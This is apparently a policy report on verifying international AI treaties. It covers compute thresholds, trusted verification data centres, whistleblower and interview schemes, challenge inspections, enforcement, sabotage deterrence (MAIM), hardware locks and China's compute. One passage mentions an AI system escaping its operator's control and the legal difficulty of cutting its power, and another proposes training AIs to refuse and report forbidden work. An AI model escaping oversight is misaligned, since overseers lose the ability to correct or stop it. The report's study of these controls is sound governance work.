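The method works because training and inference send very different amounts of data. If many groups train a 70-billion-parameter model together, each group may have to send about 140 gigabytes of corrections after every batch of data. Over a link that carries 10 megabytes a second, that takes nearly four hours instead of a second or so. During inference, 128 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second send only about one megabyte of text a second.

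The protection this gives depends on the threshold. On its own, a group of 128 H100s would need about 300 years for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, but less than four months for one of 10^24. Distributed training also weakens the limit because it needs far less communication. The limit also burdens honest companies, because large inference services now often use fast links to split each request between groups of chips.

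### A data centre that both sides trust

Several of these methods end with the operator handing sensitive data to a computer that checks it and reveals only the result. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack, Trager and colleagues make it the centre of their July 2025 Oxford report on verification. In one scheme they regard as workable, each data centre gets simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware, and the states jointly set up a mutually verified data centre, whose hardware and software both sides inspect before it handles any secrets. It can then repeat samples of declared work, or test a model for dangerous abilities, and release only the result.

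The shared data centre could be much smaller than the sites it checks if it repeats only a small part of a run, such as the 3 per cent in the example. Its small size would let each side examine the hardware closely, and even take away randomly chosen parts and dismantle them. It could be built on neutral ground.

The Oxford report deliberately makes the problem hard with four pessimistic assumptions:

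- Developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres will need checking too.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of compute will produce much more capable models.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones. The report then rates six example agreements.

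| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| **Share AI chips** | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| **Pool resources for an international goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Detect and respond to computing emergencies** | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate computing in data centres** | No | Yes |
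| **Regulate AI-enabled weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

Verification is limited politically because a state has to accept the risk that others will misuse what it shares. Most of the agreements that states could verify today resemble older treaties and don't limit anyone's AI. A cap on training, a pause or a testing requirement would all count as regulating computing in data centres.

RAND's paper, which came out in the same month, sounds more cautious. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to deal with every difficulty they identified, but expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. Someone still has to

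- show from a cluster's internal traffic that it ran only the declared job;
- design and make suitable taps and sensors, and enclosures that reveal tampering;
- build small clusters that both sides can physically secure;
- detect code and data designed to fool a partial repetition;
- predict how efficiently a job should run and how much power it should use;
- check that a finished chip matches its published design, and persuade chipmakers to adopt more secure designs.

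The two reports disagree less than their tone suggests. Oxford's "yes" depends on five years of serious effort, and RAND's list fairly describes what that effort would involve. The five-year figure is a judgement rather than a calculated estimate, and it is uncertain whether every item on the list has a solution that would withstand a state determined to defeat it. The reports are also not fully independent, since Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist, co-wrote both.

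Later work gives some support to both. Researchers have designed a gateway in detail and shown that cheap sensors can recognise training on a single chip. They have also found that power readings are a weak measure of how much work a chip has done, and that a monitor with bad reference recordings can fail without anyone noticing. None of the 2026 experiments tested a complete system in a working data centre against an operator who was trying to beat it.

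Governments that wanted an agreement sooner would have to accept more intrusion. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology, because inspectors who can walk through a data centre, count its chips and install cameras depend less on perfect sensors. Baker and colleagues also expect that the checks requiring the least preparation will rely on the people who work there.

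## Insiders, interviews and inspections

A few engineers may be able to fool a sensor, but they would know about the deception and might talk. Baker and colleagues propose three layers of verification that rely on this: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. How well these layers work depends on how many people a cheating state has to trust.

### Who would know, and who would speak

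OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. Many people not on those lists might also notice a violation. In the case of a secret data centre, these people would include builders, electricians, guards, accountants and chip suppliers, as well as the officials who ordered the project. Secret work at a declared site needs fewer accomplices, mainly the researchers, the people who manage the computers and whoever deceives the sensors.

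If each insider independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one reports it is 78 per cent with 300 insiders and 14 per cent with 30. A state can therefore make a report much less likely by keeping the group small, choosing loyal people and telling each of them as little as possible.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what makes insiders speak out, using 30 cases drawn at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers. At least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers had a moral motive. Money played a part in 27 per cent of cases, though rewards were rarely available. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 per cent of cases, and four of the 30 people received death threats. Fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on a report were common deterrents.

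Two findings are worrying for an AI agreement. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their own organisation, and in a secret state project the report might go no further. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years, far longer than the response windows in Gan's model. The sample includes only people who spoke up, and nearly three quarters of the cases were American, so it is weak evidence of how often someone in a Chinese or American military programme would contact a foreign inspector.

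A state that expects leaks can watch its employees' homes and tamper with their computers, so an encrypted website for reporting violations is not enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees make routine visits to a nearby office that the inspecting side has secured. If all relevant employees go and every visit is the same length, the employer cannot tell who reported something. During the visit, employees could also check the parts of their employer's declaration that cover their own work. An employee who knows of no violation may still notice that a declared project had twice as many chips as the declaration states.

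The employer could leave some people off the list or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and any impostor might reveal the deception. But this system works best at declared companies, because nobody would send the staff of a wholly secret laboratory to a foreign inspector's office.

The main offer to those people is asylum. The MIRI draft treaty would oblige members to give it to whistleblowers and their families, along with safe travel documents, and would treat retaliation as a violation in itself. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear inspection system has no such protection. American law offers a precedent, having let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families since 1949. Asylum might have encouraged more people like the Soviet defectors Pasechnik and Alibek, but it cannot help someone whose government has taken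 away their passport or kept their children at home.

Rewarding whistleblowers is more awkward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their reports. But a treaty violation may not produce a fine, and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see payments as bribing their citizens to betray them.

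These methods become less useful as AI takes over the work of engineers. Fewer people would be involved, though some would still build the data centres and give the orders. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training the AI systems that do the engineering to refuse forbidden work and report it. A cheating state would try to remove that training, but the people who removed it could become whistleblowers.

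### Interviews and intelligence

Interviews can expose a false declaration even when the people interviewed don't want to reveal it. Inspectors might question ten engineers separately about who worked on a model, when training began and how many chips it used, then compare their answers with each other and with the declaration. The engineers could agree on a story in advance, but preparing for every detail is hard.

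The state can coach interviewees, or frighten them by having an official in the room. In January 2003 the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that none of the 11 Iraqis his team had asked for private interviews would speak without an official present, except at Iraq's monitoring directorate. The Security Council had given inspectors the right to take interviewees and their families abroad, but people still had to agree to go. The MIRI draft would let a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. That would protect the researcher from foreign pressure but make it more dangerous to answer honestly.

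*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests using lie detectors only to decide where to investigate further, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better ones, which a repressive government could use on anyone.

Intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's permission. They can recruit someone inside a project, intercept messages, break into computers or follow payments for chips. They can also run sting operations, for instance by posing as a secret laboratory that wants to hire researchers or rent chips. The suspected state can respond with counter-intelligence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists shell companies and small organisations among the ways to evade detection.

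Countries without large intelligence agencies would depend on countries that have them. Baker and colleagues argue that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China, and on China to watch the United States, since each has strong reason to look for violations by the other. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the source, so inspectors may have to confirm the tip, as they do with suspected nuclear sites.

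### Inspecting a suspected data centre

If a contractor reports that a warehouse holds 10,000 undeclared H100s, the closest model for the response is a challenge inspection under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues adapted this kind of inspection for their draft.

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A request from any member, with the information behind its suspicion | Credible information, from a member or the treaty's own analysts |
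| **Who can stop it** | Three quarters of the council, without the votes of the two states concerned | Any member of the council |
| **Notice** | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | Access to the site within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| **Limit** | 84 hours per inspection, unless both sides extend it | 20 inspections a year in each country |

The convention gives the accused state no right to refuse an inspection, and its council can stop one only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Under American rules, officials can obtain a warrant if a private owner refuses. The MIRI draft is weaker here because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own warehouse, although doing so would look suspicious.

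An inspection can also start later than the convention's 12 hours suggest. The host has up to 36 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to bring them to the site, and the two sides may then argue about its boundary. In the slowest case in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a guide for American companies, the inspection starts 108 hours after arrival, or five days after the first notice.

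An operator could erase every file within five days. Moving 10,000 chips would be harder, because they would fill about 1,250 servers weighing more than 100 kg each, and the rules require the host, and later the inspectors, to monitor the exits. A cluster of 16 chips needs only two servers, which the operator could remove in a van before the monitoring began.

Once inspectors are inside, the host may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, a practice known as managed access. In a chemical plant, the host can cover computers and log them off. In a data centre, that would hide what the inspectors had come to see, so an AI agreement would need different rules. The host could clear away papers and switch off screens, while inspectors counted the chips, compared serial numbers with the register and traced the power and network cables. That would be enough to show whether the warehouse held undeclared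 chips. To settle a dispute about what declared chips had been doing, the inspectors would also need the stored records, which they could send to a jointly trusted computer that returned only a verdict.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The political obstacles may be greater. After a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. Governments may hesitate to request one because an inspection that finds nothing helps the accused, even if the evidence had been removed beforehand.

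### Banning research that needs few chips

A ban on research into better algorithms is the hardest rule to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an analysis of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft would set the threshold for registration at sixteen.

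The draft divides restricted research into controlled work, which researchers could continue under monitoring, and banned work, which would be illegal to do, fund, teach or publish. Each government would set up an agency to stay in touch with people in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

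Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Including other capable researchers probably brings the total to tens of thousands, which is small enough for governments to follow many of them.

Covert researchers would also have trouble using what they found. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so the researchers would eventually need a big cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes that inspectors, or software acting for them, review the code of every training run on monitored chips and look for methods unknown before the ban. A secret laboratory could then make discoveries but not apply them at any declared site. The review fails if the state also has a large hidden data centre. It also fails, for a different reason, once AI can do the research itself, because a modest hidden cluster could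 then replace most of the people who might have revealed the work.

The same paper guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. That is plausible for companies and universities, but it offers no reassurance about a government programme, because the staff would be following orders.

Critics object first that the ban would restrict science and speech. American law already treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone thinks of them, but it is unsettled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped a case against a magazine that planned to print the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, so the Supreme Court never ruled. Scher and colleagues say they dislike banning research but see no other way to keep the compute limits effective. They would exempt work on particular applications, such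 as medicine and robotics.

That exemption is hard to apply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, first appeared in a 2017 paper about machine translation. By one estimate, it cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about seven. An official reviewing the project beforehand could reasonably have considered it an application and approved it.

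The other objection is surveillance, since possible measures include monitoring software on researchers' work computers and offices that forbid personal phones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. It suggests automated checks that pass only suspicious findings to a human. Scher and colleagues answer that a race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is strong only for readers who think superintelligence is likely soon. It also does little to address the risk to researchers in countries where the police already have too much power and could cite the treaty to justify surveillance.

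### Combining the methods

Several methods together might be reliable even though no single one is. Suppose whistleblowers would expose a covert project 30 per cent of the time, interviews 40 per cent and intelligence agencies 50 per cent. If the methods are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so at least one succeeds 79 per cent of the time.

Independence is a generous assumption. A state that puts 30 loyal people in a guarded military compound makes leaks, careless interviews and foreign recruitment less likely all at once. Suppose half of all projects are that well guarded and half are careless:

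| | Whistleblowers | Interviews | Intelligence | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Careless project** | 50% | 60% | 80% | 96% |
| **Well-guarded project** | 10% | 20% | 20% | 42% |
| **Average** | 30% | 40% | 50% | 69% |

The averages for each method are the same as before, but the combined figure has fallen from 79 to 69 per cent. A capable state would choose the well-guarded version and face a 42 per cent risk of being caught. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a 79 per cent risk deters a state unless it expects to gain more than 3.8 times what it would lose if caught. At 42 per cent, that threshold falls to about three quarters of the loss.

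It therefore makes sense to combine methods that fail for different reasons. Even if its staff stay loyal, a state would still have to explain chips that appear in a Taiwanese factory's records but cannot be found, or a warehouse that uses as much electricity as a town. Insiders can also expose attempts to defeat the technical checks, since someone has to tamper with the chip or falsify the meter. Challenge inspections add less than a fourth independent method would, because they happen only after something else has raised suspicion.

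### The cost of false alarms

Using more methods also produces more false alarms. Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 organisations, two of which are cheating. Each of the three methods independently detects cheats at its original rate and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest organisations.

| Methods that must agree | Cheats caught | Honest organisations flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
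| **Any one** | 79% | 142 | 1% |
| **At least two** | 35% | 7 | 9% |
| **All three** | 6% | Fewer than 1 | 49% |

If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, almost 99 per cent of alarms are false, because honest organisations far outnumber cheats. Inspecting every flagged organisation would expose many innocent companies' secrets and, if they were all in one country, exceed the MIRI draft's annual limit of 20 inspections several times over. Requiring flags from two methods makes the number of inspections manageable but misses about two thirds of the cheats.

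Existing whistleblower offices already have to sort through many tips to find the important ones. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Many of the other tips may have been true but too minor or too vague to earn a reward, and Beri and Baker report complaints that the SEC's 30 to 50 staff who sift tips are far too few. An AI office would also have to expect deliberate false tips. A rival company might send one to provoke an inspection, and a cheating state might send many to hide a true report among them.

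## What happens after a violation is suspected

Inspectors will be unable to confirm or dismiss some alarms. Much of the research on AI verification doesn't cover what happens next. Scher and Thiergart, for example, left enforcement out of their survey. But a state considering cheating will care less about whether inspectors notice something than about how other governments respond.

### Evidence short of proof

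A power reading that looks like training, a gap in the chip register and an engineer's story can all have innocent explanations. More inspection reduces the doubt but seldom removes it, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither came from a seismologist.

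Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a warehouse holds undeclared chips, and they ask to inspect it. If cheats refuse 60 per cent of the time and honest owners 10 per cent, a refusal raises the chance to 40 per cent. If the owner agrees and the inspectors, who would find hidden chips 70 per cent of the time, find nothing, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent. Neither result is conclusive. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes, so treating a refusal as proof can be a grave mistake.

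How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If a step would do harm H to relations with an innocent state and good B if the state is guilty, it is worth taking when the probability of guilt is above H/(H + B). A request for an explanation that would do 1 unit of harm or 19 of good is worthwhile above 5 per cent. A missile strike that would do 300 units of harm or 100 of good needs a probability above 75 per cent. In the case of the refused inspection, where the probability of guilt is 40 per cent, the government would be justified in going well beyond a request for an explanation, but should stop well short of a missile strike.

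Baker and colleagues suggest intermediate steps, such as closer checks at one site, a temporary pause of a computing cluster, and partial penalties. They also raise the problem of assigning blame. If someone trains a forbidden model on rented chips, the culprit could be the customer, the cloud company or a government behind either. They propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since both are likely to notice them before foreign inspectors do. Other states could then hold a government responsible for a violation it should have noticed, without proving that the government ordered it.

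Even a temporary pause may be hard to carry out. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because someone can cut the power to all the chips in a monitored site from a single point. But Colgan, Bradley and colleagues found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. If the company did not act voluntarily, officials would probably have to go to court. In two recent incidents, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Before joining an agreement, governments would need to pass shutdown laws that also cover backup power.

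### From complaint to penalty

The MIRI draft treaty requires an accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can request an inspection, and inspectors must get access within 24 hours of the council's decision. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber attacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

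If the council decided at once, inspectors could be inside about six days after the complaint. In that time, the 200,000 missing H100s from the earlier example could do about 40 times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only 4 per cent of a run of 10^27 FLOP. The timetable is therefore fast enough to interrupt a very large run but far too slow to enforce the limit.

The council could be much slower than the inspectors. It decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting any member take protective actions on its own, which can include an attack, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish the action's purpose, target and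 conditions for stopping, and it may not use an attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

Scher and colleagues spell all this out because they think a clear threat deters better and written limits make abuse less likely. But a powerful member that attacked on weak evidence could presumably also block the review's verdict.

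Governments could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, as in the arrangement Daley describes. Under that arrangement, the two sides must declare any large training run before it starts, but they face no cap on AI. An undeclared run is a violation whatever its purpose, which is easier to judge than a breach of a ban based on danger. Daley concedes, though, that a state expecting a lasting lead would have little reason to give its rival such warning.

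Some penalties could also take effect unless governments vote to stop them. Under the 2015 Iran deal, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, although Russia and China rejected the result. An AI agreement could treat a refused inspection as a breach after a fixed number of days, so nobody would have to prove what was inside the inspected building.

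The injured side can also resume its own development without anyone's permission. In Gan's model of the response window, this threat deters cheating. But carrying it out restarts the race, which may be worse for both sides than a small violation. A more believable version would let the injured side match the violation. If one country secretly trained a model at five times the limit, the other could do one run of the same size under inspection, and the agreement would otherwise continue.

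A state might also leave the agreement openly. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government that is leaving to build superintelligence is the least likely to comply. In practice, the rule serves as a warning that other states may attack a government that keeps its chips.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

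In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence that can begin without a treaty and is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If all states expect this, they have little reason to make such a bid. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this standoff may arise by default. The sabotage could escalate from cyber attacks or tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

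The threat has to come before the rival succeeds, which is an important difference from nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for a nuclear first strike to be worthwhile. Suppose the strike costs I, disarms the enemy with probability π, and otherwise brings retaliation that costs D. The prize V must then satisfy

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π

If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.1, the prize has to be worth more than 9,100. Retaliation makes attacking less attractive, but the loser of an AI race might be unable to retaliate, because in this model the winner dominates it in every field. Deterrence by retaliation would then fail. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on pre-emption, so critics should not judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation.

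Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states can see rival AI projects well enough. A government could hide a data centre or spread training over many sites, and even a visible project might not reveal how dangerous its AI was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that they recommend transparency and verification to improve it. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM causes the problem, but a state that threatens to stop a project must still detect it early enough to act.

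Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work at present. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and most companies' security is lax. Protecting all this would take time that a racing state could not spare. Wildeford and Delaney respond that a state can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. The Stuxnet case supports their argument. This computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

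Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues object that a state threatened with attack may as well pursue its AI programme, because it loses the programme whether it gives in or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still push a determined state away from the most dangerous methods and make it spend money on defences. That would be a smaller benefit than preventing the race.

**Are the red lines clear?** Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja name the point at which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation with full autonomy. David Abecassis, one of the MIRI draft's authors, objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months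 to years. The line is also less clear than it looked in 2025, because AI already does part of the research at the leading companies, and its share may keep rising without any obvious day on which the work becomes fully autonomous.

They add that deterrence can work even when red lines are vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the country's power grid. This is weak evidence, since nobody knows whether a rival would otherwise have attacked. Everyone would also notice a national blackout, whereas deciding whether AI research has crossed a red line requires a judgement about work inside someone else's laboratory.

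Wildeford and Delaney consider the biggest problem to be whether retaliation would stay limited. The American nuclear policy review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyber attack, so a Chinese attack on an American data centre could lead to nuclear war. If China feared that more than American dominance, its threat to attack would not be believable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state attacks its AI infrastructure. Such commitments would protect American companies, but relying on sabotage for deterrence becomes more dangerous as each side promises more firmly to punish it.

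Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with small attacks that signal their concern and leave time to negotiate. They also argue that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who attacked, because the attack still stops the project. But a victim that cannot identify the attacker may blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. An attack also serves as a clear warning only if the victim recognises it as a warning.

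Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* later assigned probabilities to the steps in the argument. Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he estimates a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, but they show that deterrence depends on several uncertain steps.

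Delaney also says that supporters of MAIM should want, among other things, remote data centres, which an attacker could destroy with fewer deaths, and less than the highest level of cyber security, so that rivals can see what is happening without resorting to missiles. Few companies would accept either measure voluntarily. Both sides of the debate agree that verification would make the standoff more stable, because a state that can check its rival's work has less reason to attack on suspicion.

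### Detecting a violation or blocking it

Under an agreement that only detects violations, a state that defects openly has all its chips ready to use. If it had a million H100s, each averaging about 4 × 10^14 operations a second as in the example of the missing chips, it could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP 29 days after expelling the inspectors.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider fitting AI chips with a secure processor like the one described earlier. This device could also block forbidden work, and it would disable itself if someone tried to break in.

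A defector would then have to break the protection before starting. If technicians could convert 10,000 chips a day, the same run would take about 76 days, plus the time to find a method. A state could secretly find the method in advance by working on a few chips. If it discovered a software flaw that unlocked every chip at once, the run would again take 29 days. A built-in block therefore gives a defector the smaller head start only if breaking one chip does not make it easy to break the rest.

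A licence that expires is a simpler way to stop the run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) lists revoked licences and chips that deactivate themselves among the possible penalties. If each licence lasted a week, the defector could complete about a quarter of its run before the chips stopped. Neither design would affect ordinary chips that a state had hidden or made in secret, so inspectors would still have to look for those.

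Inspectors would also have to check that factories were not producing chips with faulty locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in a thousand, and physically examining some of those in great detail. If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63 per cent chance that the sample included at least one. With 10,000, the sample would almost certainly include one. This is good protection against secret training, which needs many chips. But a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and the chance of testing it is only 0.1 per cent.

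Blocking chips creates a new danger, because whoever designs the licensing mechanism might leave a hidden flaw that lets them shut down another country's chips. In a crisis, that could disable AI systems that the country's hospitals and armed forces depend on. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each supply a processor, and that the device lock itself if the two disagree. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work. But a bloc could still lock the other side's chips if it could send its own processor a hidden signal telling it to disagree.

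Governments could also abuse the rules openly, for instance by blocking work that helps their political opponents. Aarne and Petrie's safeguards include requiring consensus among approvers for new rules, and a basic set of rules that serves as a fallback and a kind of bill of rights. But the consensus requirement could also prevent governments from tightening the rules as algorithms improve. A state that wants weaker limits can keep them by blocking every update if the fallback is too permissive. If the fallback is too strict, one state can keep the others' computing restricted until they meet its demands.

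Chips secure enough for this are probably years away, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on detecting violations and responding quickly.

### States that never join

The MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that one reckless project outside the treaty could undo the restraint of everyone inside it. Companies in countries that haven't signed could also undercut firms that pay for safety, researchers could move to those countries, and members could secretly send forbidden work there.

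MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing would be enough to restrain countries outside it. Outsiders could not buy new chips or rent time on the coalition's, and their existing chips would wear out. They would also face import bans on their AI services and other trade restrictions. Countries that joined would get supervised access to the coalition's compute, and poorer members would get technical help. If a country outside the coalition still tried to build superintelligence, members could resort to sabotage or force.

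This would slow most countries a great deal. At the same speed per chip as before, a state with 20,000 H100s would need about four years for a run of 10^27 FLOP. But the compute needed for the same result has been falling by two thirds a year. If that continued, a run started two years from now would take just over five months to match that result. MIRI acknowledges that better algorithms could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage, but expects that a state with little compute would need many years to get that far. The delay depends on members keeping to their own ban on research, since discoveries made inside the coalition could leak out.

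The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the obvious precedent. It has 191 members and offers them peaceful nuclear technology in return for restraint. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have done so too. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how to treat a country that defies such rules. Those sanctions were severe, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

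Legitimacy is another difficulty, because the two countries with the most AI compute would decide how much everyone else could have. Smaller states might reasonably suspect them of protecting their lead. Access to shared compute would address this suspicion better if the coalition could not withdraw it during an unrelated dispute.

The use of force would be even harder to justify. The MIRI draft invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter ties that right to an armed attack, and many lawyers reject strikes against a danger that is not yet imminent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members of an AI agreement could promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, but that promise would not bind a target country outside the agreement.

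A country outside the agreement might also have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A coalition that bombed a Russian data centre would face the same risk of escalation as the United States and China do under MAIM. MIRI admits that members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were unsure they could stop an outsider.

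Finally, the plan needs outsiders to have no chip industry of their own. MIRI considers it virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips if the United States, China and their close allies all take part. This seems right for now, because few companies supply the essential machines and memory. An outsider might manage with a larger number of worse chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret chip factories to become feasible as the compute needed for a violation falls, though they think the factories would still be easier to find than the computing sites they supplied. The argument is much weaker if China stays out, because the coalition would then be trying to withhold chips from a nuclear power that makes its own.

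## China: capabilities, distrust and the first talks

A coalition could neither cut China off from compute nor safely bomb its data centres, so any lasting agreement would need China's consent. How much each side would give up by signing depends partly on the gap between their AI capabilities, which analysts estimate at three months to several years, depending on what they measure.

### How far behind Chinese models are

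Most comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of these are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

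The lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index since January 2026.

The size of the gap also depends on the test. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

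None of these figures covers companies' private models. Raschka points out that the closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Chinese companies may have better unreleased models too. A company can use such a model for its own research, so the gap between private models matters most in a race, and outsiders cannot measure it.

### China's compute

The gap in compute is much wider. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published soon after the Supermicro smuggling charges of March 2026, counted chips by how Chinese companies had obtained them.

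| Source of the chips | Middle estimate, in H100-equivalents | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| **Bought legally from foreign companies** | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| **Smuggled** | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| **Made by Chinese companies** | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| **Abroad, used over the internet** | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. A separate estimate, based on how much compute China's AI companies would need to train and run their models, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk is confident of its total only to within an order of magnitude. It raised its middle estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 on news of the Supermicro case alone.

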